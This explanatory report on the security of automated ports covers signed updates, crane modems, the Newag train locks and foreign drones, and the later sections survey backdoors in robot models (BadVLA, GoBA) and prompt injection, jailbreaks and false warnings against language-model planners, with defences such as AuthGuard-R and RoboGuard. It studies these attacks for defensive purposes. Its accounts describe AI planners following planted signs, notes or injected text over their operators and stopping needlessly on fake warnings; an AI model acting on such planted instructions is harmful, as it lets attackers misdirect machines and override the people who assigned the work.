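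Losing the radio link is a hazard even if an attacker has no cryptographic keys. In 2023, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) advised railways to prevent the loss of communication with end-of-train devices on long trains. These devices cannot safely apply the emergency brakes every time a hill blocks the signal.

A terminal truck can stop within a few metres, so its safety controller can brake when it receives no valid commands. A failed key check then causes some delay at the port, but the truck can still brake. Ports that buy new trucks therefore have much less reason than railways to accept unauthenticated commands.

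## Suppliers, software updates and remote maintenance access

A secret key stops strangers from commanding a truck, but not someone who holds the key legitimately. The truck's maker usually holds it, because it writes the software, issues updates and logs in remotely to diagnose faults. The maker could misuse this access, or an intruder could break into the maker's computers and use it. Someone could also alter a component, such as a modem or a trained model, before the truck reaches the port. In all these cases the software or commands arrive with valid credentials, so the truck cannot reject them on technical grounds.

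Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise, and a single one can reach many customers at once. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service altered a product made by the American software company SolarWinds, and nearly 18,000 customers received the altered version, according to U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command. The intruders spied on only a small group of valuable targets among them.

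### What each step of an update proves

An update starts with the build, in which the maker's computers translate the programmers' source code into the file that a truck runs. A compromised build computer can add code that no programmer wrote, so the finished file may not match the source code. The SolarWinds intruders added code this way, and the company then signed the altered product as its own.

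A reproducible build exposes tampering introduced when software is built from its source code. The maker sets up the build so that the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. An auditor can then repeat the build on separate computers and compare the results. The supplier has to let the auditor see the source code, and the comparison does not expose malicious code already in it. The method also works poorly for neural networks, because training involves random choices and small rounding differences, so two runs rarely produce identical files.

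The next step is signing. The maker computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file and its version number, and signs it with a private key:

h = H(file, version)

s = Sign(private key, h)

The truck recomputes the update's hash h and checks the signature s with the matching public key. The public key cannot create signatures, so a thief who takes a truck apart cannot sign an update. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved exactly this file, but not that the file is harmless. A maker can require signatures from any two of three people in different offices, so that one stolen key is not enough. But all three may unknowingly sign a tampered build.

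An update file may pass through the internet, the port's network and a technician's laptop before it reaches a truck. Checking its signature reveals any change made along the way. An attacker on the route can still hold back an update so that a known flaw stays open. To counter this, the maker can regularly sign a short notice that identifies the latest version and expires after a few days. A truck with an expired notice can then alert its operator.

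Before installing an update, the truck has to check the update's version as well as its signature, because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. Rollback protection stores the lowest acceptable version number in a counter that can only increase, and the truck rejects any update with a lower number.

Rollback protection can prevent an operator from undoing a faulty update. Suppose version 13 closes a security hole in version 12 but brakes badly on wet ground. If the trucks have raised their minimum accepted version to 13, the operator cannot go back, and the maker has to release a repaired version 12 as version 14. Trying version 13 on five trucks first would reveal the braking fault, but the other 95 would keep the security hole in the meantime. A trial on a few trucks also gives little protection against a malicious update, which can stay inactive until the whole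 fleet has it.

The start-up check, or secure boot, runs each time the truck switches on. Code fixed in a chip verifies the first program, which verifies the next, and so on. This proves only that the truck started with approved software. An intruder may still exploit a flaw to alter the software while it runs.

### Modems and remote access in Chinese-built cranes

The state-owned company Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC) made about 80% of the quay cranes in US ports. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command has carried out 11 missions on Chinese-built cranes, with sensors in place for hundreds of days in total. Its teams found cellular modems on some of them, including one on the spreader (the frame that grips the container) that was missing from the electrical drawings.

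The spreader modems connected to a computer with full control of the spreader and bypassed the port's firewalls and monitoring. An intruder could have used this connection to disable the spreader, probably even against the crane operator's commands. The modems had no function in normal operation and are no longer on the cranes. The teams also found modems in crane lifts, but these are used to call for help if someone is trapped and seemed to have no digital link to the crane's internal systems.

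Accounts differ on who ordered the spreader modems and why. Congressional investigators reported that the modems were not part of the contracts and that port officials could not explain them. But Pekingnology's *ZPMC rebuts U.S. spying accusation over cellular modems* points to a letter, quoted in the *Wall Street Journal*, in which a port operator said it knew about its modems and understood that they were for a diagnostics service it had not signed up for.

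ZPMC denies wrongdoing. One of its engineers told the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in April 2024 that 99% of its cranes leave the factory without a cellular modem, and that the rest have one at the customer's request. CBS News' *Chinese cranes at U.S. ports raise homeland security concerns* reports that the company later said its own investigation had found no evidence of hidden modems, and that it had no capability, intent or motive to disrupt a US port. The modems certainly existed, since the Coast Guard published photographs of them. The diagnostics service is a plausible innocent explanation, but an unused modem wired to a crane's controls is a security weakness regardless of who installed it.

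The evidence therefore shows a capability but no use of it, as the Coast Guard teams observed no malicious activity on the cranes. This is weak reassurance because, according to U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command, most missions were meant to find vulnerabilities rather than intruders, and an intruder would probably use the crane's built-in functions. Such activity is hard to distinguish from ordinary work without individual accounts and central logs.

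A more serious allegation, reported by gCaptain, is that the FBI found intelligence collection devices on ZPMC cranes in Baltimore. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that the equipment was on the ship that delivered the cranes, and gave no details of what it was. The claim about the cranes themselves remains a suspicion.

The teams also found many weaknesses that have little to do with China, including default passwords, shared administrator accounts, computers running Windows XP and remote logins exposed to the internet. Crane technicians had often installed remote access themselves, because the computers sit at the top of a crane as high as a 20-storey building. A container-reading feature sends camera images over the internet to ABB, a Swiss-Swedish company. Murray (2026) reports in *High-tech boardings and old-school threats* that the biggest threats to American ports were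 often as basic as a phishing email.

Replacing the cranes would be slow, so ports can reduce the risk more quickly by securing the ones they have. *Quay Crane's Key Strategies* (van der Poel, 2026) finds that deliveries in 2025 still depended heavily on Chinese manufacturers and that this dependence is hard to reverse. The US government planned additional duties on Chinese cranes but has suspended them until 9 January 2027 (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension*).

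### The Polish trains that stopped after servicing

In 2022 the independent Polish workshop SPS overhauled several Impuls passenger trains, which then would not start. RailTarget reports that when SPS coupled a working Impuls to one of them to tow it away, the working train stopped too. With more than half of its trains out of service, the Lower Silesian Railway had to change its timetable. The manufacturer, Newag, attributed the stops to a "safety system", which the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention.

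SPS faced daily contract penalties and hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. In December 2023 the researchers reported that the trains' software contained stopping conditions unrelated to any fault, such as a long stay at the coordinates of an independent workshop. They also found an undocumented sequence of cab controls that released the lock. Rollingstock Agency lists other reported conditions, including a distance of one million kilometres, and notes that several trains failed to start after 21 November 2022.

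Newag (2025) calls the accusation an absurdity and a lie. It argues that it has no interest in causing faults because maintenance is only about 5% of its business. It also says its reputation depends on reliability, which it puts at 99% for Impuls trains. These arguments concern motive and do not explain the code that Dragon Sector described.

*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw in July 2024 for defamation and copyright infringement, demanding almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). When the copyright case opened that August, Newag conceded that the researchers had not modified the trains' software, according to Woźniak in *Newag admits*. This rules out Dragon Sector as the source of the locks but does not establish who planted them.

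Polish competition and law-enforcement authorities also took up the case. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began auditing a contract for 17 Newag trains in March 2024, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*, though opening an audit is not a finding against the company.

The Polish evidence is stronger than the crane evidence because trains in regular service stopped. The researchers linked the stops to code, but responsibility and intent remain disputed. Whatever a hidden lock's origin, other attackers can also use it once they learn which condition triggers it.

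### Restrictions on foreign-made drones

American restrictions on drones are based mostly on what a foreign maker might do. Since December 2023, federal law has barred US agencies from buying drones from companies linked to China. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment, added all new foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on this list cannot be approved for sale in the United States, but owners may keep flying models that were already approved. In January 2026, the FCC temporarily exempted some drones, including those the Pentagon had already vetted.

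It is well established that a drone maker can install new code through its app and limit where customers' drones fly. In 2020 the security companies Synacktiv and GRIMM found that DJI's Android app could install new code from the company's servers without going through Google's app store. DJI said this was meant to stop people from using altered apps to evade flight limits. The company has also long used software to keep customers' drones away from airports, and in January 2025 it turned most of these blocks in the United States into warnings. A maker with this kind of control over flights could also ground its customers' drones.

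There seems to be no public evidence that a manufacturer has sabotaged drones used by a port or railway. DJI asked for a security review, and a law passed in 2024 gave US agencies a year to conduct one. The agencies published none before the FCC acted, so outsiders cannot check the technical basis for its decision. Officials also worry about espionage, since inspection drones photograph infrastructure in detail. Rules based on the country of manufacture may reduce a foreign government's influence, but they do not show whether a permitted drone checks its updates properly.

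### Hidden triggers in trained models

A trained model can contain a lock that no one can find by reading its code, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. A backdoored model works normally until a chosen cue, the trigger, appears. The attacker trains it for two goals at once:

minimise L(f(x), y) + L(f(x + t), y*)

The first term rewards the correct answer y on an ordinary image x, and the second rewards the attacker's answer y* when the image contains the trigger t. An obstacle detector trained this way could learn to recognise people reliably except when they stand near a certain sign. An adversarial patch has to exploit a weakness the model already has, but a backdoor's designer can choose almost any everyday object as the trigger.

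Acceptance tests measure how a machine performs in ordinary conditions, where a backdoored model performs well. If a port tests a truck on 10,000 container moves, and the trigger appears by chance in one move in a million, there is about a 1% chance that the test will include the trigger. Even then, one odd result will probably look like an ordinary error.

Recent experiments have targeted models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of robots built on large pretrained models, uses the BadVLA backdoor as its example of poisoning in the model itself. The 2025 BadVLA paper reported that the robot failed nearly every time the trigger was present but performed normal tasks almost as well as before. The backdoor also survived further training, so a port cannot count on removing one by retraining a purchased model on images of its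 own yard.

In another 2025 experiment, GoBA, the robot carried out the attacker's chosen task in 97% of cases when a particular physical object was in view, and performed normally otherwise. State Backdoor, published in 2026, used a robot arm's starting position as the trigger, so nothing unusual has to appear in the camera image. That attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

These experiments used robot arms handling small objects, often in simulation, and the attackers controlled some of the training. They show that the method works, but not that anyone has planted a backdoor in a terminal truck. Printed patches are less reliable in a yard, and visual triggers may be too.

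*SoK*, a 2025 survey of humanoid robot security, found many studies of attacks on learned components but few of defences against those attacks. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, if secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing from outside the model will find. Inspecting the model's internal structure may still expose this particular type of backdoor.

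A port can ask for signed records of the training data and of everyone who changed the model, which makes tampering easier to trace. It can also compare the model's results with those of a second detector that a different supplier trained on different data. A trigger planted in one is unlikely to affect the other, unless both suppliers started from the same pretrained model.

### Limiting what a supplier can reach

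A software inventory lists every component in a machine and its version. When somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used library, the port can quickly find which trucks contain it. But the supplier usually writes the list and may omit components, by mistake or on purpose. The crane modem missing from the drawings shows why a port also has to inspect the hardware. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command recommends regular physical audits. It also reports that the ports with the best-protected cranes had challenged suppliers' remote-access demands during contract negotiations.

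Remote maintenance can create the same exposure without any hidden device. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. It found that Yutong could access the battery and power controls over the mobile network for updates and diagnostics. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus, though not steer it. Ruter reported no misuse.

With time-limited access, the connection stays closed until the port approves a particular job. The technician logs in with a personal account that reaches only the machine being serviced, and the access expires when the job ends. For cranes on an isolated network, the Coast Guard teams suggest using a single designated network port and cable, with staff unplugging the cable afterwards. They also want the people who monitor the network to know about each connection.

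If a supplier needs twelve four-hour sessions a year, the connection is open for 48 hours, about 0.5% of the time. This gives an intruder who finds an old password far fewer chances to use it. It helps less against one who has taken over the technician's computer and can wait for the next session. The port therefore also has to record what the technician does and park the machine during the work. Any new software should go through the same signature and version checks as a regular update.

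### Attestation and packet timing

Attestation lets the port check which software a truck has started. A security chip in the truck keeps a running record, and the truck adds the hash of each program before starting it:

new record = H(old record, hash of next program)

A change to any program changes the final record. The port sends the truck a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number together with the record, so an attacker cannot reuse an old signed record. The port then compares the record with the values it has approved.

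If the maker supplies those approved values automatically, a malicious update from the maker will pass the check. If the port keeps its own list, an unannounced update produces a value that is not on the list, even though the maker's signature is valid, and the port can keep the truck parked until it gets an explanation. Attestation still cannot show that the approved software is free of backdoors.

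*Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, 2026) combined attestation with a check on the timing of commands. The researchers tested both on a small wheeled robot that received 50 speed commands a second over Wi-Fi. Attestation added 314 milliseconds at start-up, which would hardly matter to a terminal truck. But the researchers attacked only the network and never tried to start the robot with altered software or a counterfeit chip, so they measured the delay attestation adds but not the protection it gives.

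For the timing check, the controller varied the gaps between commands at random, following a bell curve. The robot then calculated the kurtosis of the last 250 gaps, a measure of how often extreme values occur:

K = average of (gap − mean gap)⁴ / (variance of the gaps)²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The robot raised an alarm if the kurtosis fell below 2.0 or rose above 4.5. The attack diverted commands through another computer, which changed the speeds in the commands before forwarding them. This extra handling disturbed the timing enough for the robot to detect all 20 attacks, although ordinary measures of delay and packet loss showed almost no sign of them. Nineteen of 20 runs without an attack raised no alarm.

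With only 20 trials, detecting 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86%. One false alarm in 20 would be far too many in a port. If each run corresponds to one five-second window, a truck would raise about 36 false alarms an hour, and a fleet of 100 would raise about one every second. A truck at 25 kilometres an hour travels about 35 metres in five seconds, so the check would often come too late to prevent a collision.

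The stated timing pattern is also physically impossible. The gaps average 20 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, so about one in six would have to be negative. The real gaps must have followed a different distribution. The alarm limits may not suit another robot or network, and an attacker with a faster relay might disturb the timing less than the test attack did.

Authenticating each command would have stopped this attack, so timing checks are most useful for older machines where authentication cannot be added. These checks offer little protection against a compromised supplier, because malicious software inside the controller can send harmful commands with the correct timing.

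## Planners built on language models and the instructions they should not follow

Authenticated commands and signed updates do not protect a machine from text that its own camera picks up in the yard. A conventional planner usually ignores the text on a sign, but a planner built on a language model can read it and act on it. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads and the model follows it. The attacker needs no key or login, and the resulting command carries a valid authentication tag because the machine's own planner issued it.

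Robot developers use language models because people can state a task in ordinary words and the models can handle situations that nobody programmed. A port operator might ask a drone to photograph any damaged fence near a certain berth. The experiments so far used robot arms, small vehicles, drone images and simulated households, so applying their results to ports takes some inference.

### From a request to a plan

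*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) describes a typical system. An operator types a request, and software on a nearby server combines it with a description of the camera scene, notes on earlier steps and a set of safety rules to form the prompt. A language model, often run by another company in the cloud, returns a plan. A program on the server then translates each step into commands and sends them to the robot by radio.

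A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as lists of numbers. It produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the whole prompt and on the answer so far. A vision-language model also converts images into lists of numbers of the same kind. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write this as:

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

I is the image and p is the written prompt. The functions f_v and f_t convert them into the common form, f_l is the language model, and y is its output, such as "deliver to bay 12".

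The operator's order and the words on a sign therefore reach f_l in the same form. Developers can label the two differently and train the model to give them different weight, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat them differently. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to this lack of strict separation. Spoken warnings cause the same problem on robots that turn speech into text and add it to the prompt.

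Models do make some distinction between their task and their observations. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) added false text to either a simulated kitchen robot's task or its list of observations. A blunt instruction achieved 50% of the attacker's goals in the task but only 20% in the observations. Text that imitated a system override achieved 50% in both places, and a false contamination notice achieved 60% in the task and 70% in the observations. These figures are rough because each condition had only five runs, and the model tested, GPT-4o-mini, is an older one.

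A vision-language-action model, the type that the backdoor experiments targeted, directly outputs movements many times a second, such as a small shift of a gripper, instead of a written plan. It mixes trusted and untrusted input in the same way but is harder to supervise. Another program can read a written plan such as "deliver to bay 40" and reject it before the truck moves, but it can work out the destination only gradually from a stream of small movements.

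### Jailbreaks and misleading signs

In the first well-known attacks on such robots, the attacker was the person giving the orders. In 2024 Robey and colleagues introduced RoboPAIR, which automates jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model breaks its safety rules. One language model writes a request, examines the robot's answer and revises the request until the robot's model returns harmful commands that the robot can execute. The researchers tested RoboPAIR on a self-driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot with GPT-4o, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog with GPT-3.5. It often succeeded in 100% of attempts.

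Those models are now old. In a port, a jailbreak would require an insider or a stolen login, while a misleading sign only has to be placed where the camera can see it.

Burbano and colleagues searched for signs that work from many viewpoints. Their program varied the wording and colours, tried each version on a set of images, and kept the versions that most often produced the attacker's chosen answer. The researchers assumed that the attacker could query the model beforehand and knew its standing instructions. They then tested the signs on new images. In three tasks they inserted the sign digitally, and in the fourth they printed it and photographed it with the camera of a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another vehicle.

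| Wrong decision the attacker wanted | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lands on a crowded roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone follows the wrong car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car makes an unsafe manoeuvre | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle drives on, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
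| Small vehicle drives on, printed sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The signs had less effect on InternVL2.5 than its success rates suggest, because that model often made the wrong decision even without a sign. In the driving task, the sign added only 18 percentage points.

The choice of words mattered most. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, while signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time. Optimising both words and colours raised the rate to 72.8% on the images used for the search. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so staff who don't read those languages might not recognise one as an attack.

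In one example, GPT-4o generated a warning that the vehicle could crash if it moved forward, then recommended moving forward because of the sign. A safety controller with its own obstacle sensor could still brake in that case, but it would not react to a drone following the wrong car.

### Notes, false records and spoken warnings

Sorting goods is closer to port work. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of a real robot workspace with three baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note. A model decided which item should go into which basket. The study tested 20 misleading notes and a harmless one in 5,670 trials, without moving a robot.

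The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused an error. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator, the system or a safety rule succeeded in 57–80% of trials with GPT-4o and 63–80% with Gemini, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never succeeded.

A more detailed order did not protect the models. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41.2% of the time when the order stated the full sorting rule, compared with 21.3% for the simplest order. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives a note something to overwrite. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read the scene correctly but followed the wrong source. A port that stores these explanations could use them to find the cause of an incident afterwards.

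The researchers also tested three defences. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| An instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| A second query to the same model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Software that covers all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

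Covering all text works only if the robot does not need to read anything, and port machines often need to. A shipping container carries a standard number of four letters and seven digits, so a separate program could read the number and pass on only text in that format. This would block written instructions but not a false container number, so the port would also have to compare the number with the job order.

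An attacker can also give the planner false facts instead of instructions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, altered the text records that describe a robot's surroundings, such as where an object is or which step comes next. In a port, the equivalent would be a yard record with the wrong position for a container. They assumed that someone had already corrupted part of the system that produces these records.

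They tested newer models in three simulators, counting only tasks that the robot completed correctly without an attack.

| Model | Plan adopted the attacker's goal | Robot achieved the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.1% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.0% | 47.8% |

Injecting false facts worked better than injecting commands. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ordinary injected commands changed 80.5% of plans and achieved the attacker's goal in 34.6% of cases. This gap offers little reassurance, because it arises partly from impossible steps and poor plans. The simulated robots completed only 25–69% of their normal tasks with the same model, and a more capable robot would probably carry out more of the attacker's plans too.

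Liu and colleagues also made a real humanoid robot leave its route and walk towards a computer. In this single demonstration, the researchers typed in the description of the robot's surroundings themselves, so they did not test whether an attacker could corrupt it through the robot's sensors. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several related attacks as tested only in simulation.

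Spoken warnings pose a different problem, because a robot should stop when someone shouts that a person is in danger. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, added short false warnings to the speech transcript of a simulated home robot. With the five most effective phrases and no defence, the four models they tested chose to stop in 67.6% of cases on average. Two different warnings worked better than the same warning twice, probably because the models treated them as independent evidence.

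Telling the models to distrust all audio reduced the average to 11.7%, but it also cut their response to genuine hazards to below 7% in every model. Qwen3-VL-32B stopped less often but still failed to continue its task in 98% of attacks, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warnings. Steinberg and Gal conclude that a language model should not decide alone whether a spoken warning is real. On a quay, a worker's emergency button or the safety controller's sensors can stop a truck without the model.

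Newer models have not solved the general problem. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested software agents, not robots. In its hardest scenario, text alone never misled GPT-5.5, but text combined with an image did so in 90% of attempts.

### A safe move outside the job

A smuggler needs a truck that drives normally to the wrong place. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, address this case by applying two separate tests to every action that a planner proposes:

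safe: S(s, a) = 1

authorised: a ∈ Π(s, t)

Here s is the state of the machine and its surroundings, a is the proposed action and t is the time. S equals 1 if the action breaks no safety rule in that state. Π(s, t) is the set of actions that the job permits in that state at that time. The machine acts only if S equals 1 and a is in Π(s, t). For example, it does not drive to the correct bay while a person stands in the lane, because that is unsafe, or to the wrong bay along an empty lane, because the job does not permit it.

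The set Π comes from a signed mission. Software, possibly with a language model's help, turns the operator's request into a fixed list of fields: which robot may act, which actions, objects and areas the job allows, the limits on speed or force, the conditions that must hold, and when permission expires. If the request is ambiguous, the software prompts the operator to clarify it. The operator then confirms the list and signs it with a private key. As in an authenticated command, a unique number and the robot's identity prevent anyone from reusing the mission later or on another machine.

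The language model plans the job but cannot change the signed mission. A program called the authorisation gate translates each step of the plan into a standard form and compares it with the mission field by field. If a field is missing or unclear, the gate rejects the step.

Each piece of information also has a source label, such as operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio or model. The label does not show whether the information is true. Rules specify which sources may change which fields. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, and a camera may report a closed door, but only an operator or supervisor may change the destination, and they must sign a new version of the mission to do so. Riskier actions can require two or more approvals.

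Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who fully controls the language model can get an unauthorised action past the gate only by forging a signature or finding two missions with the same hash. Both are practically impossible with modern cryptography. But the proof assumes that the gate works correctly, that it receives the machine's true state, and that the standard form of each action matches what the machine will physically do.

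### A false sign in the container yard

Suppose a dispatcher signs a mission for truck 17 to take a container from quay crane 3 to bay 12. On the way, the truck's camera captures a sign that says bay 12 is closed and drivers should use bay 40, where an accomplice is waiting. The planner then proposes a route to bay 40.

| Check | Signed mission | Planner's proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 17 | 17 | Pass |
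| Container | The one on the job order | The same one | Pass |
| Speed | At most 25 km/h | 20 km/h | Pass |
| Path | No obstacle within braking distance | Clear | Pass |
| Destination | Bay 12 | Bay 40 | Fail |
| Source of the destination | Dispatcher | Camera | Fail |

A safety check alone would let the truck go to bay 40, because the path is clear and the speed is low. The authorisation gate rejects the new destination, so the truck waits and queries the dispatcher. If bay 12 really is closed, the dispatcher signs a new mission for bay 40 and the truck continues.

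The attacker could instead swap the signs on the two bays. The planner then proposes "bay 12", which matches the mission, but the truck drives to bay 40. To prevent this, the gate has to check the truck's position against surveyed coordinates, not the bay's sign. Authorisation then depends on positioning, so a false satellite signal could also send the container to the wrong bay while every field appears correct.

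A bribed dispatcher can also defeat the gate by signing a mission for bay 40, which the gate will then enforce. An intruder can do the same by taking control of a dispatch system that signs missions automatically, whether or not that system uses a language model.

### What the AuthGuard-R trials measured

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorised actions by hand, including a wrong destination, a wrong object and a reused mission. They also wrote seven legitimate actions. A safety-only check let all eleven unauthorised actions through. With the authorisation gate added, the system blocked all eleven and accepted all seven legitimate ones.

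The safety-only result shows that safety and authorisation differ, but not how often the difference matters, because the researchers designed every attack to be physically safe. The seven legitimate actions are also too few to estimate the false rejection rate. All seven were accepted, but that is compatible with a rate of up to about 35%, which would paralyse a port.

The next experiment tested whether real language models would propose unauthorised actions. Each model received a task and false text presented as coming from a camera, microphone or printed note. The attacks used either a fixed script that became more forceful over up to three rounds, or wording that a second model revised after each answer. The table shows how often the models followed the false text.

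| Planner | Fixed wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The planners followed the false text in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. With fixed wording, the planner using Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a substitute object in all ten trials that offered one but resisted nearly all other attacks. The planner using Qwen2.5 7B followed every attack in five of the six categories and resisted only attempts to make it use a tool or sensor outside the job.

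A gate that compares two destinations should reject a mismatch every time, so the result of 109 out of 109 mainly confirms that the program works as written. The greater risk is that the mission omits a necessary condition. In an early test, the gate let a robot return to its base when it should have continued working, because the researchers had forgotten to state that it could return only when its battery was low. Once they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

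Chepuri and Srivastava call their results preliminary. They checked proposed actions in symbolic form and did not connect the gate to a robot or a full simulator, so they did not test how it performs with changing surroundings, sensor errors or long tasks. Both planners are small models, much less capable than the strongest models of 2026.

### RoboGuard and training the model

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran and colleagues introduced in 2025, checks plans for safety. A separate language model, which the attacker's prompts do not reach, turns general safety rules into exact conditions for the objects and places on the robot's map. A program based on formal logic then looks for the plan closest to the original that satisfies these conditions. In tests with jailbreaking attacks, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

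RoboGuard is better than AuthGuard-R at handling dangers that depend on the situation, such as carrying a load through a doorway that people are using, but it does not check who authorised a destination. An operator could add a rule that a particular container may go only to bay 12. However, the rule would change with every job, and the port would need proof of who had changed it, which a signed mission provides.

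The two methods could work together, with RoboGuard testing safety and AuthGuard-R testing authorisation, but nobody seems to have tried this yet. Chepuri and Srivastava used a simple safety check of their own, so their results do not show how many of the eleven actions RoboGuard would have stopped.

Developers also try to train the planner itself to ignore false instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, and both priority over text from other sources. The model became more resistant to attacks, including kinds that were missing from its training. This resistance is useful even when a gate checks the planner's output, because fewer plans are rejected and fewer trucks are stopped.

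Resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Qwen3-VL-32B followed only 5% of the misleading notes in Samarakoon and colleagues' test, but without a defence it stopped for 84% of the most effective false warnings in Steinberg and Gal's test. Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of the model whose safety training had been removed by other developers. It stopped about as often as the original (14.5% against 13.8% across all their tests), which suggests that the weakness comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

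Even a 5% success rate may be too high in a port, because a sign can stay up all day. If each passing truck has an independent 5% chance of following the sign, the chance that at least one follows it exceeds 50% after 14 trucks. But trucks that run identical software and see the sign from the same angle may all ignore it or all follow it.

Filters that search for suspicious text protect only the channels they inspect. *RIPA* (2026) describes a simulated robot whose filter checked incoming user messages. One attack bypassed the filter by changing the model's standing instructions.

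### How much flexibility a strict mission leaves

The most practical objection to signed missions is that they remove the flexibility the port wanted from a language model. If an operator has to list every permitted object, place and action in advance, a conventional planner could do the job without reading signs.

This objection is correct for most container moves, but it is a reason not to use a language model for them. The job order already names the container and the destination, so a strict mission gives up little and the model adds little. If a port uses a language model anyway, the mission can specify the result and leave the method open. The model can still choose between permitted lanes, decide whether to wait behind a lorry, and explain a delay to the operator in plain language.

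The mission can also list alternative destinations, but each one gives an attacker another place to send the container. If the mission permits two bays, a false sign can at most send the container to the other permitted bay. If it permits the whole yard, the authorisation test can't stop a false sign from sending the container anywhere in the yard.

Changes outside the mission need a new signature, which takes staff time. Suppose 100 trucks each make six moves an hour. If 1% of moves need a change, dispatchers receive six requests an hour and can check each one. If 10% do, they receive one a minute and may start approving them without looking. A port should therefore measure both how many legitimate changes a gate blocks and how many attacks it stops. *RoboJailBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for robots that use language models, scores defences on both security and usefulness.

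The objection is stronger for open-ended work such as inspection. A port cannot list in advance everything a drone may find, so the mission has to be broad. The port can still limit the area, the height, the flight time and where the drone may send its pictures. But within those limits the model selects what the drone examines, and a false sign can influence that selection.

An attacker could, for example, put up a sign with the false message that a section of fence has already been inspected. If the drone skips that section, each action it takes is still safe and authorised, so the gate has nothing to reject. A port can reduce this risk by listing the points that the drone must photograph and comparing the list with the pictures after the flight. This check reveals skipped sections, but not cases where a false sign leads the model to report real damage as harmless.

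## Dispatch systems and fleets with a compromised member

A signed mission keeps a truck from following a false sign, but the truck cannot check the records the mission is based on. If the port's central software has the wrong position for a container, the signed mission will be wrong too. An intruder who can change these records can misuse a whole fleet without tampering with any vehicle.

### How false records move the wrong container or block a yard

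For each container, the terminal operating system records the number, place in the yard, weight, any dangerous contents and the ship it will leave on. It also records the release right, which specifies who may collect the container. At many ports, drivers have proved this right with a code, so anyone who learned the code could collect the container.

The data in the dispatch system changes by the second and includes the open jobs, each truck's position and battery charge, and the lanes reserved for each truck. Before a truck enters a junction, the dispatch system reserves the junction for it, and other trucks wait until it has left. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *PortAgent*, a study of dispatching with a language model, that vehicles arriving early cause queues and those arriving late leave cranes idle.

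Suppose an intruder swaps the recorded positions of containers A and B. When a customer orders A, the crane lifts B and a truck delivers it as instructed. A camera that reads the container's number can reveal the swap, because the job order names A. But if the intruder gives an accomplice the right to collect A, the correct container leaves with the wrong person, and the camera check can't detect this because the number matches the order. To detect it, the terminal has to compare its records with those of the shipping line, which knows who is entitled to the cargo.

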